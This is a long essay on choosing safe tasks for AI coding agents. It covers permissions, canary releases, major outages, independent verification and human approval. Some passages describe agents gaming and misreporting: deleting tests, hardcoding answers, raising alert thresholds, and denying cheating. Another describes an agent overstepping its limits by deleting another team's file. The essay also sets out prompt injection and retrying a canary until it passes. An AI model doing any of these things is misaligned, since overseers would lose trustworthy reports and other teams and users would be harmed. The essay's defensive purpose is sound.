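Attackers can plant instructions in the web pages, bug reports, emails and logs that agents read, which security researchers call prompt injection. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* traces both prompt injection and ordinary mistakes to agents using real authority on the basis of judgments that may be wrong or manipulated. Better detection of hostile text reduces the risk but can't remove it.

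Exposure to such text should be treated as multiplying an agent's reach. An agent that errs by accident is unlikely to take the most harmful action its credential allows, but an attacker can aim for that action. The worst case should therefore get much more weight for an agent that reads messages from strangers than for one that reads only the company's own reviewed code.

How far a mistake can spread depends on the agent's permissions, even for a task that looks like an ideal early choice, such as sorting public bug reports. If the agent can only attach labels, a hostile report can at worst cause wrong labels. If it can also read the customer database and post public replies, the same report might get it to publish customers' details. Making the database read-only wouldn't prevent this, because the agent could still post what it reads.

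A completed task doesn't show that an agent behaved safely. Jarmak cites a benchmark in which Zhou and colleagues planted risks in 328 tasks and ran them 6,560 times with various agents. In about two-thirds of the runs, the agent finished the task but also did something unsafe. The tasks were artificial, so the figure isn't a rate for ordinary work, but it is a good reason to check what an agent did as well as what it delivered.

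*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that least privilege is necessary against injection but must be combined with defenses that separate instructions from data. A team could have an agent read the bug reports without access to customer data or any way to post, and accept only labels from a fixed list as its output. A hostile report could still put a bug in the wrong queue, but it couldn't make the agent send anything to the attacker.

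## How soon would a mistake be noticed, and how many users would it reach first?

An agent's permissions limit what a mistake can damage. If a fault does harm gradually, the damage also depends on how long it runs and how many users have received the change. Observability shortens that time, and progressive delivery limits how many users get the change. A team should consider time and users together because the harm is roughly the product of the two.

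### Harm as people multiplied by time

A simple formula gives a first estimate:

harm in user-hours = users × share exposed × (time to detect + time to recover)

Suppose a service has a million users, and a faulty release goes unnoticed for 30 minutes and takes another 10 to withdraw. If everyone gets the release at once, the harm is 1,000,000 users × 40/60 hours, or about 667,000 user-hours. If only a canary group of 1% of users gets it, the harm is about 6,700 user-hours. The fault would have to run in the canary for almost three days to do as much harm as the full release does in 40 minutes.

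Google's reliability engineers use a similar unit, "Bad Customer Minutes". They measure the time until users are no longer affected, not the time until someone fixes the bug (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026, *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages*). "Time to recover" in the formula should mean the same thing, because switching off a broken feature ends the harm even if the repair takes a week.

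The formula assumes that the fault affects exposed users all the time. If only some of their requests fail, the result should be multiplied by the fraction that fail. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, the new version receives 5% of the traffic and fails 20% of those requests, so 1% of all requests fail. The formula also doesn't work for harm that happens all at once, such as the PocketOS deletion.

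Reducing the share of users exposed to a mistake usually limits the harm more than responding faster does. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI-written hypotheses about the cause of an incident cut Google's average time to mitigate by 10%. Dashboards that gather evidence for a particular incident cut it by about 44% for the incidents they supported. Even if a 44% cut applied to the whole 40 minutes in the example, a full release would still expose users to the fault for 373,000 user-hours. The diagnostic tools are still worth having because they also help with faults that the canary misses.

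### How a gradual release works

A canary release has four steps:

1. A rollout tool installs the new version on a small part of the service, the canary. The rest of the service, or a sample of it, is the control group.
2. Both groups handle real traffic over the same period, and the monitoring system records errors, crashes and response times separately for each.
3. An analysis program compares the two groups and returns a pass or a fail.
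4. After a pass, the tool installs the version on a larger group and repeats the comparison. After a fail, it restores the old version, pauses or alerts a person.

The separate records matter because a bad canary barely changes the overall error rate. In Google's example, the canary's error rate is 20%, which is clearly a problem, but the overall rate is only 1%, which could be noise.

The comparison has to allow for chance. If 0.1% of the control group's requests fail, a canary of the same quality that handles 10,000 requests should have about 10 failures, usually between 4 and 16. So 13 failures are no reason to stop, but 30 almost certainly mean the new version is worse.

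Comparing the service before and after a release is much less reliable than comparing the canary with a control group. If the release goes out on Monday morning, a before-and-after comparison would compare weekend traffic with weekday traffic. The canary and the control group both receive Monday's traffic, so the new version is the main difference between them.

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a Google system that automated this comparison and evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day. Each check applies a statistical test to one measurement from both groups, such as the crash rate, and the release fails if any check fails. The system needs at least five minutes of data, and it learns what is normal for each service.

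Because of that learning, if someone keeps retrying a release that fails, the system eventually treats the bad behavior as normal and lets it through. A person would probably get suspicious after a few attempts, but an agent told to finish the release might not. Repetition weakens a check even without any learning. If a check catches a bad release 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, the release has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. An agent therefore shouldn't be able to rerun a failed canary without limit.

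**Rings** are groups of machines or customers that get a change in a fixed order, often the company's own staff first, then volunteers, then everyone else. Cloudflare uses rings to update the system that runs its customers' programs, starting with customers who don't pay. It updates the least critical groups faster than the most critical.

A fault may get through one ring and still do limited harm. Suppose a release goes to 1% of a million users for an hour and then to 10%, where someone notices a fault after 30 minutes and takes another ten minutes to withdraw the release. The total exposure is about 77,000 user-hours. That is much worse than if someone had withdrawn the release after 40 minutes in the 1% ring, but still about a ninth of the exposure from releasing to everyone for 40 minutes.

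Feature flags can turn off a faulty feature within seconds, and they can also introduce a new one gradually. The team installs the new code with the feature off, then turns it on for its own staff, then for 1% of users, and so on.

An agent with permission to change flags can cause an outage even if it can't deploy code. According to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025), a configuration change in May 2025 mistakenly disabled a flag in the company's virtual machine service, causing problems that lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes.

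With automatic rollback, the rollout tool restores the old version when a measurement crosses a threshold, which saves the time it takes to find a person. This works only if the old version is still safe to run, and it may not be after a database migration or a later security fix.

There is little published evidence on how many incidents these measures prevent. The navigation app Waze estimated that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users notice, according to Chamley of Google Cloud. Google helped build the release tool that Waze uses, so it had a reason to publicize the figure. Even at that rate, three-quarters of incidents would still happen.

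Some companies now see canaries as protection against bad AI-written code. Dauginis and Chen write in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that CloudKitchens, which runs kitchens for delivery restaurants, uses canaries for over 80% of its service releases and over 95% of those on its critical path. The company hadn't yet seen its code get worse and credited careful human inspection for this, but it wanted a lighter protection in case that changed.

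### Outages in which a change reached everyone at once

CrowdStrike's security software runs on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company released a data file that the software used to detect suspicious behavior on Windows machines, and machines that received the file crashed. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions of the software went to the company's own staff and then to early adopters before other customers. The data files skipped these stages because they were meant for responding quickly to new attacks.

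CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected machines that hadn't yet received it. The others took much longer to recover. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors (copies of the program) were online by 29 July, ten days later. The company now sends these files to a canary and then through successive rings, with time to collect measurements at each. Customers can also choose when and where they receive the files.

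Google Cloud's June 2025 outage began when a policy with blank fields reached every region within seconds and triggered a fault in code that Google had released region by region. Engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and had found the cause within ten, according to Google's incident report to customers, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). The code had an emergency off switch, but applying it everywhere took until minute 40. In the largest regions, so many programs then restarted at once that they overloaded a database. Google (2025) put the whole outage at three hours.

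The new code had no feature flag, and Google concluded that one would have let it catch the fault in staging. It promised to put all changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default, and to roll out such policies gradually even where the business wants them to apply everywhere immediately.

Cloudflare had two such outages within three weeks. On 18 November 2025, its network distributed an oversized data file for its bot detector. According to *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), an automated test detected the failures within three minutes, but engineers took about two hours to become confident that the file was the cause. By this timeline, the main disruption lasted about three hours, though Cloudflare later put it at two hours and ten minutes.

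Cloudflare was updating a database one part at a time, which made the failure harder to diagnose. Every five minutes, a program queried the database to generate a new file. The file was bad if the query ran on an updated part and good otherwise, so the whole network kept failing and recovering. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when the company's status page, which ran on somebody else's systems, happened to go down too. Each file went to every server at once, so engineers had no unaffected servers to compare with the failing ones.

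The December outage began while Cloudflare was gradually rolling out a larger memory buffer to protect customers from a newly discovered security hole. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger buffer, so engineers turned the tool off using a system that sends changes to every server within seconds. Nobody had ever used the off switch on the type of rule involved, and using it triggered a bug that had been in the code for years (Cloudflare, 2025).

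Since then, Cloudflare has built a system called Snapstone, which packages configuration changes, releases them gradually, monitors the results and automatically rolls back changes that cause problems. Teams can use it for data files like the one from November and for switches like the one from December.

| Outage | How fast the change spread | First detection | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | To Windows machines as they connected, without stages | Not reported | File withdrawn after 78 minutes, about 99% of sensors online after ten days |
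| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Worldwide within seconds | Within 2 minutes | Faulty code off after 40 minutes, outage over after three hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | To the whole network, every few minutes | 3 minutes | About three hours |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | To the whole network in about a minute | 3 minutes | 25 minutes |

Faster alarms would have made little difference in these cases. Detecting the December fault instantly would have shortened Cloudflare's 25-minute incident by only three minutes. Changing 1% of its servers first, known as a canary release, would have reduced the share of traffic that broke during those 25 minutes from 28% to about 0.28%. A canary release would probably have shortened the November diagnosis too, because engineers could have seen that the fault appeared only on machines with the new file.

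All three companies already released their programs gradually, but each had a faster way to release configuration or data and a good reason for using it. Editing security rules could therefore be a reasonable early task for an agent if the rules go through a canary, but a very bad one if they reach every server in a minute.

### What a canary can miss

A canary catches a fault only if the fault happens there. If each request has a probability *p* of triggering it, and the requests are independent, the chance that *N* requests all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

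1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

For a 95% chance of seeing a failure, *N* has to be about 3/*p*. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 canary requests. How long that takes depends on the traffic:

| Requests to the whole service | Requests to a 1% canary | Time to reach 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 per second | 100 per second | 5 minutes |
| 100 per second | 1 per second | 8 hours 20 minutes |
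| 1 per second | 1 every 100 seconds | About 35 days |

Seeing one failure isn't enough if other requests are failing too. With an ordinary error rate of 0.1%, a canary that handles 30,000 requests has about 30 failures anyway, and three more could easily be chance. At that rate, the canary needs about 900,000 requests before the extra failures exceed three standard deviations, a common threshold. That takes two and a half hours on the busiest service in the table and more than ten days on the middle one. Removing a service's routine errors lets its canaries detect a mistake after far fewer requests.

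A larger canary reveals a rare fault sooner, and few users are harmed before it does. If the fault breaks one request in 10,000, about three requests will have failed by the time the canary has handled 30,000, whatever its share of the traffic. But if a fault breaks every request, a larger canary does much more harm. It therefore makes sense to start with a small canary and expand it, as Google recommends. The first stage catches crashes and failed requests, and larger stages provide enough data for subtler measurements.

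Even a large number of requests won't reveal a fault if the condition that triggers it is missing. CrowdStrike's file required the program to compare 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted any value for the last input, so the program never had to read it, and four of those files worked. The faulty program had gone through its own staged release months before the file that exposed the fault. Similarly, a canary that runs only at night won't reveal a fault that appears under the evening load.

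**Slow data corruption** may produce no errors. An agent might change how a program rounds the lines of an invoice, so that every total is a few cents too low. The requests succeed and the pages load quickly, so the canary passes within the hour. By the time an accountant notices at the end of the month, the mistake has gone undetected for several weeks and reached 100% of users.

One way to catch this is to send a copy of each real request to the new version and compare its answer with the old version's, while giving the customer only the old answer. In the invoice example, the comparison would show the wrong totals before any customer received one. Google warns that the copied requests can interfere with the real system if the two versions share stored data. The copied requests also must not charge anyone's card.

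Corruption can also spread from the canary to the control group. If both use the same database, the 1% of machines in the canary can write bad records that all the others read. Both groups then get worse together, so comparing them doesn't reveal the problem. Google therefore recommends also checking the service against fixed targets, such as a maximum error rate.

Low-traffic services may never give a canary enough data. An internal tool with 12 users doesn't need a canary, because a mistake can't reach many people. The lack of data is more serious for a program that pays 5,000 employees once a month, because it runs only 12 times a year and a mistake in any run could affect all of them. The team could run the new version alongside the old one and compare the payments before sending any. Without that comparison, the team should rate the change as a release to everybody.

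**Changes that can't be split** affect everyone from the start. If a company has only one customer database, an agent can't delete a table from it for just 1% of customers. Some changes could be split, but nobody has built a way to do it, as with Google's policies. Until somebody does, the canary that protects the rest of the system shouldn't count in the task's favor.

### What must be visible when an agent acts

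During an outage, engineers want to know what changed just before it. Cloudflare deployed the database change behind its November outage 23 minutes before the first errors reached customers, but took two hours to trace the errors to the file causing them. Cloudflare has since made a company-wide log of changes mandatory. Such a log matters more with agents, because they can make many small changes in the time a person takes to make one.

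Each of an agent's actions should appear in the log under the agent's own identity. If an agent deletes a server using an engineer's credential, the deletion will be logged under the engineer's name, and people may waste time asking the wrong person. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also require a complete record of each agent's actions that nobody can alter. According to Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, Google's command-line assistant logs both what the AI proposed and what the person approved, so people can tell later whether a bad command came from the agent or from a change made during approval.

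The log records what the agent did, but not whether it worked. Checking that requires measurements that don't depend on the agent's report, which can be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly said a rollback would fail. After Google's AI Operator attempts a repair, it waits for a set period to see whether the alert clears, and a separate control program checks the machines. Google's canary analysis also separates checking from acting, since the program that evaluates a release can't change production.

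An agent shouldn't be able to change the measurements that people use to judge it. If the ticket is "stop the disk alert", deleting old files would clear the alert, but so would raising the threshold from 90% to 99%. The agent might raise the threshold without intending to deceive anyone, because that also satisfies the ticket. Its credential should not let it change alerts or thresholds for the systems it works on. A program that runs outside those systems and places a test order every minute is harder to get around, because it checks what a customer would experience.

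Some faults are visible only to customers. Google's Detectr uses AI to group complaints from social media, support tickets and product forums, and reports a possible outage when many complaints describe the same problem. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that it was the main way many outages were escalated, and that it saved customers hundreds of hours of disruption in total. It can't prevent the first complaints, but it could help teams find faults like the wrong invoices sooner.

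Monitoring also has to keep working during an outage. In June 2025, Google took about an hour to publish its first notice of an outage because its status page had failed too, and some customers saw nothing because their own monitoring ran on Google Cloud. Cloudflare found that a network-wide outage could lock its staff out of the tools they needed to fix it. It built backup access for 18 key services, and more than 200 people practiced using it in April 2026. A team that relies on an agent for repairs should check whether the agent could still reach its tools during an outage, and whether a person could take over if it couldn't.

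An agent's repairs need the same treatment as its other changes. Bilal and colleagues give the example of a service that slows down after a deployment. The agent looks up recent changes, checks a few measurements and proposes a fix. The fix then goes through a canary with conditions for rolling it back. A team may shorten this process in an emergency, but a wrong repair that reaches everyone can be worse than the original fault.

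### When waiting becomes the bottleneck

Agents have greatly increased the number of changes at some companies. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) reports that the hosting company Vercel handles about six million deployments a day and that coding agents trigger more than half of them, up from under 3% six months earlier. Many of these deployments are previews that no customer sees, so production changes have probably grown less. paddo also cites a survey of 200 engineering leaders in which 94% rated AI-written code as better than human code at review, while 78% had seen more production incidents that they traced to it. The survey came from New Relic, which sells monitoring, and it didn't track individual changes from review to failure. Still, the results are consistent with AI-written code having faults that appear only under real traffic.

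Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that fixed waiting periods and standard canaries will become bottlenecks at this pace. Google's canary guide advises running only one canary at a time, since overlapping ones can affect each other's measurements. A team that follows this advice and releases 20 changes a day can give each canary up to 72 minutes. If agents raise that to 80 changes a day, each canary gets at most 18 minutes.

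Each of the obvious ways around this has a drawback. Putting several changes into one release saves canary time but brings back the problems of large releases. Shortening each canary lets more of the rare faults through. Cloudflare overlaps its releases, and in one week it deployed a single system more than 50 times in waves, often while earlier releases were still spreading. Overlapping seems workable for a company that can measure each version separately in each group of customers, but it would be confusing for a team with one dashboard.

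Google proposes "adaptive progressive rollouts", in which sensitive automated checks evaluate the system's health continuously, at machine speed. The paper doesn't give a method, but one possibility is to let a release proceed only after enough evidence has accumulated. For example, a rule might require 30,000 canary requests without a significant rise in errors. The busiest service in the traffic table would meet it in five minutes, so a fixed one-hour wait would be 55 minutes longer than necessary. The middle service would need more than eight hours, so an hour would be far too short. The rule could also require more evidence for a change to payments than for a new button color.

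Better software can reduce unnecessary waiting, but some problems take time to appear. A program that slowly runs out of memory may take two days to fail, and a problem that occurs only under peak load may not show up until the evening. Some changes will therefore need a minimum waiting time however good the checks are. Adaptive rollouts should help Google much more than a company with one request per second, which would still need 35 days to reach 30,000.

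Stopping all releases whenever something goes wrong is a poor substitute. In *The Freeze Paradox* (QCon San Francisco, 2026), two Netflix employees argue that blanket freezes delay bug fixes and security patches, and that the waiting changes flood into production when the freeze ends. At 80 changes a day, a one-week freeze would leave 560 changes waiting. An organization that freezes its agents' releases should release the waiting changes gradually afterwards, starting with the security fixes.

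## Can the result be checked before it takes effect?

A canary limits how many users a fault reaches, but some users are still affected. A check before release can stop the fault before it reaches anyone, including in changes that nobody can undo or release gradually. Its protection depends on which faults it can detect.

Suppose a company that delivers coffee by subscription gives an agent the ticket "Delete accounts that nobody has logged into for 12 months". The agent's program compiles and passes tests in which it deletes an account unused for 13 months and keeps one unused for 11. A mathematician could even prove that the program deletes every account the ticket describes and no others. But many subscribers never log in because their coffee arrives anyway, and the program deletes their accounts. The checks missed this because they only compared the program with the ticket, and the ticket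 was wrong.

### What each kind of check establishes

The first four rows of the table are automatic checks, ordered by how much passing each one proves. The last two rely on judgment, which can assess more kinds of problems but gives weaker guarantees.

| Check | What a pass establishes | Task it covers well | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler or type checker | The program is well formed and its parts fit together | Renaming a function everywhere it occurs | A valid program with the wrong formula |
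| Existing test suite | The answers are right on chosen examples | Fixing a bug without breaking tested features | A fault on an input that no test uses |
| Comparison of old and new behavior | Both versions agree on the inputs tried | Making a slow program faster | A mistake that the old version also makes |
| Formal proof | A stated property holds for every input the proof covers | Showing that a file reader never crashes | Harm that the property doesn't mention |
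| Review by another model | A second reader found no problem | Finding likely mistakes in a long edit | A mistake that both models tend to make |
| Human judgment | Someone who knows the purpose accepts the result | Deciding whether a feature meets customers' needs | A subtle fault in long, plausible code |

The same task can be easy to check in one codebase and hard in another. If an agent renames a function but misses one of its 300 uses, the build will fail in a language that checks names in advance. In a language that looks names up only while the program is running, the mistake may go unnoticed until a customer does something that runs that line.

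Comparing old and new behavior can catch faults such as wrongly rounded invoices. It works best when the old behavior defines what is right, but it still helps when the task is meant to change some totals. For example, a change to Swiss tax should alter only Swiss invoices, so any difference in a German one is suspicious.

None of the automatic checks can reveal that the specification is wrong. Ghanem argues that the people a system is for should decide what it does, and that even a large group of models can't question the specification it receives. The second claim seems too strong, because a reviewing model with access to the order history might well notice that thousands of the "inactive" accounts are still paying for coffee. But the company has to decide whether those accounts should stay, so somebody who understands the business should read the ticket before the agent starts.

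### Why the check must be independent

*Soei* (Khan and Kumar, 2026) analyzed 45 real coding-agent sessions and estimated that 23.4% of code-editing episodes (plausible range 17% to 36%) ended with no independent verification after the last edit. Of the 322 to-do items that agents marked complete after editing, 186 had no verification between the edit and the mark. The sample is small, but "done" in an agent's summary is still weak evidence that the work was checked.

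A check that the agent writes for itself may repeat the agent's mistake. If the agent reads "03/04" in a supplier's file as 3 April when the supplier means 4 March, its tests will expect 3 April too. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) reviews research on the tests that agents write while fixing bugs. Many of these tests only displayed what the program was doing and would not have failed on a wrong answer. Agents also wrote tests about as often on the tasks they failed as on those they solved.

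Ghanem expresses the value of independence in a formula based on a 1985 model of human-written software. For each case that comes up, let *b* be the chance that the agent introduces a flaw and *t* the chance that the check misses it. Then:

escape probability = E[*b*]E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

E means the average over all cases. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when *b* and *t* tend to be high in the same cases. Multiplying the two average rates omits the covariance, so it underestimates the risk if the check is more likely to miss mistakes in the cases where the agent is more likely to make them.

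Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard:

| Cases | Chance of a flaw (*b*) | Chance the check misses it (*t*) | Chance a flaw escapes (*b* × *t*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Hard half | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.126 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.064 |

Flaws escape in 6.4% of cases, while multiplying the averages gives only 0.10 × 0.40 = 4.0%. The difference of 2.4 percentage points is the covariance between the two rates. Nearly all the escapes come from the hard half, so if a team kept those cases for people, flaws would escape in only 0.2% of the cases it delegated. That is a strong reason to divide a type of task by difficulty before ranking it, as long as someone can recognize the hard cases in advance.

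The formula assumes that, within any one case, the agent and the check err independently. This may be too optimistic if the same model writes and reviews the code, because it could misread something in the same way both times.

A team can measure the problem by planting flaws that the agent didn't write and comparing the share of them that the check misses with the share of the agent's own flaws that it misses. In the example, the check misses 40% of flaws planted evenly across the cases but 64% of the agent's own, a ratio of 1.6. A ratio of 1 would mean independence. Ghanem recommends measuring each type of flaw separately and repeating the measurement whenever either model changes.

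Compilers, memory-error detectors and proof checkers don't learn from the code that models train on, so there is no reason to expect them to share a model's biases. But each covers only some kinds of error. A memory-error detector, for example, won't detect that a page shows one customer another customer's orders.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Kerner's survey showed that many organizations let coding agents review their own code. Using another company's model as the reviewer is an obvious improvement, and two 2026 experiments give some idea of how much it might help.

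In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defense program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) built on that experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, giving the original specification to five coding agents, which used 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 random acceptance tests. The researchers then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

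The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the triangle has an obtuse angle, a smaller circle can contain it. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits an ambiguous clause about angles, but the circle mistake looks more like an ordinary geometry error.

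Having three programs vote on each answer still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting therefore protects well against one unusually bad program but not against a mistake that two of the three share.

The acceptance tests also missed faults. Of the 48 programs that passed all 200 tests, 21 later failed on at least one input. A program that fails on 419 of a million random inputs has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. A team that wants a 95% chance of catching such a fault needs about 7,200 random tests, or a few tests that target the difficult geometry.

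*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, that share fell below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

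Both experiments tested models on writing programs, not reviewing them, so they are indirect evidence about review. They suggest that a reviewer from a different model family is worth having, and that telling the same model to "be a strict reviewer" probably adds much less. Ghanem also cites research in which models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. If that continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model will catch a smaller share of them.

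### Passing the tests isn't the same as acceptable work

METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 pull requests written by AI agents. The pull requests fixed real problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores fixes by running tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would not have merged roughly half of the AI pull requests that passed the tests.

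That figure accounts for the reviewers' strictness. When METR showed them human-written changes that the projects had merged, they accepted only 68%. Some of the AI changes were untidy or ignored the project's standards. Others broke something elsewhere or didn't fix the problem at all.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, as human contributors normally can. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. Current agents would probably do better, but a test suite still won't measure whether the next developer can understand the code. A team should record each reason for rejection separately, because poor style in an internal tool matters little, while a fix that breaks another feature is a reason to require stronger tests.

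Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI found that some tests in the original SWE-bench were so specific that a correct fix could fail them. It later explained that tests from a pull request can be too strict because developers wrote them to validate one particular change. Bhati reports an audit of 138 tasks that a leading model didn't consistently solve; 59.4% had serious problems in the tests or the task description. If a good agent keeps failing a test, somebody should read the test before concluding that the agent can't do the task.

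### When agents game the check

An agent can also satisfy a check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. It might delete a failing test, or write code that recognizes the test's inputs and returns the expected answers.

The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which uses 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) is 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

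In one scenario, the agent had to free space in a build cache that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A check that measured only free space would have passed this run.

These rates are better for comparing models than for predicting how often agents will cheat at a particular company, because cheating depends heavily on the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Perhaps the instruction made passing the tests look like the real goal.

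Cheating also spread between agents. 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected it. If agents share a record of past attempts, a team should remove rejected cheats from it, since a "rejected" label gives little protection.

Asking the agent whether it cheated isn't a reliable check either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a British government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test, counted any action that broke the rules or went outside the permitted scope as cheating. It treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may have missed some cases.

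An agent can also game a check by finding the answers. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a test with information it wouldn't have in the real setting. The same could happen in a company if the expected outputs are in a folder the agent can read. A team can reduce the risk by keeping some tests where the agent can't read or edit them, and by having a person look at every change the agent makes to the tests it can see.

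### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

A proof covers every input that meets its conditions, not just the ones someone tested. Until recently, proofs took too much work for most teams. According to Anthropic, verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a company that specializes in formal verification. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding programs many generated inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of the small test programs that feed inputs to the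 libraries. For any input under 64 MB, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code).

Nobody has to read the proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), because a proof checker can check every step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again. The checker is a small, verified program. Writing proofs is an excellent task to delegate because a failed attempt wastes only computing time. People still need to read the statement that the agent has proved, which is far shorter than the proof.

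Proofs that are easy to produce also make other tasks easier to delegate. Suppose a team wants an agent to speed up a library that opens image files from strangers. One memory error could let an attacker take over the server, so an expert would normally have to study every line of the new code. If the agent must also prove that the new version has no memory errors, the expert no longer has to look for them.

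But the proof covers only crashes and similar errors, so the library could pass while showing every picture upside down. A separate comparison with the old version's pictures would catch that. The proof also applies only to the chosen test programs, so it doesn't cover functions they never call. It assumes a model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor, so it doesn't cover the different code produced when the library is compiled for another kind of processor.

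### When checking takes as long as the work

Bhati uses the term "Verification Tax" for the burden of making sure that an agent's work is good enough to release, including reviewers' time, test machines, rework and the faults that escape. Bhati cites a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers that suggests this burden can be large. Autonomous agents increased commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Weak demand for more releases could explain some of the gap, but review and testing are likely causes too. At Google, the average change takes its author about 60 minutes of active work between sending it for review and submitting it.

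A simple calculation shows when delegation saves a person's time. Let *w* be the time to do the task by hand, *s* the time to describe it to the agent, *c* the time to check the result, and *q* the chance that the result is acceptable. If the person does the task by hand after a failed attempt, the expected time is:

*s* + *c* + (1 − *q*)*w*

Delegation saves time only if *s* + *c* is less than *qw*. The table applies this to three imaginary tasks, with times in minutes.

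| Task | By hand (*w*) | Describe (*s*) | Check (*c*) | Chance acceptable (*q*) | Expected time with the agent | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug in code with strong tests | 60 | 5 | 10 | 80% | 27 | 33 |
| Fixing a similar bug in code without tests | 60 | 5 | 50 | 80% | 67 | −7 |
| Rewriting a report program whose old output is on file | 480 | 20 | 30 | 70% | 194 | 286 |

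The report program saves the most time, even though the agent is least likely to get it right, because comparing its output with the old reports is quick. A better model would hardly help with the bug that has no tests, because even an agent that was always right would save only five minutes if somebody still spent 50 minutes checking. Skipping the check would save the team much more time, but one in five of the fixes it accepted would be bad.

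Better tests would help far more. If a developer spends six hours writing tests that cut the check on each later fix from 50 minutes to 10, the team recovers that time after nine fixes. An agent can draft the tests, but the team has to filter the drafts. Bhati describes a tool at Meta that automated this filtering. In a trial on Instagram's code, 75% of the generated tests built correctly, 57% passed reliably and 25% increased test coverage. Engineers accepted 73% of the tool's recommendations across a series of trials.

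Teams should measure the time saved, because people can misjudge it. In an early 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced developers expected AI to make them faster but took 19% longer with it. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the figure is out of date, but a team can still misjudge the time saved if it times only the writing of the code.

The effort needed to check a result can also depend on what the result is. If an agent looks for security holes and reports one with a working demonstration, an engineer can run the demonstration in a few minutes. But an engineer can confirm a report that there are no holes only by repeating the search. The search is still a good early task for an agent, provided the team acts on the holes it finds and doesn't treat a report of none as sufficient reason to release the software.

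## Does having a person approve each action make it safe?

Many schemes put their riskier tasks under "execute on approval", where the agent waits for a person's permission. Its value depends on how many bad commands people stop. Grigorev read that his agent was about to run Terraform's destroy command and let it go ahead. One case can't show how often people let bad commands through, but Anthropic has since tested this on a much larger group.

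### A dangerous command in every session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester allowed it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

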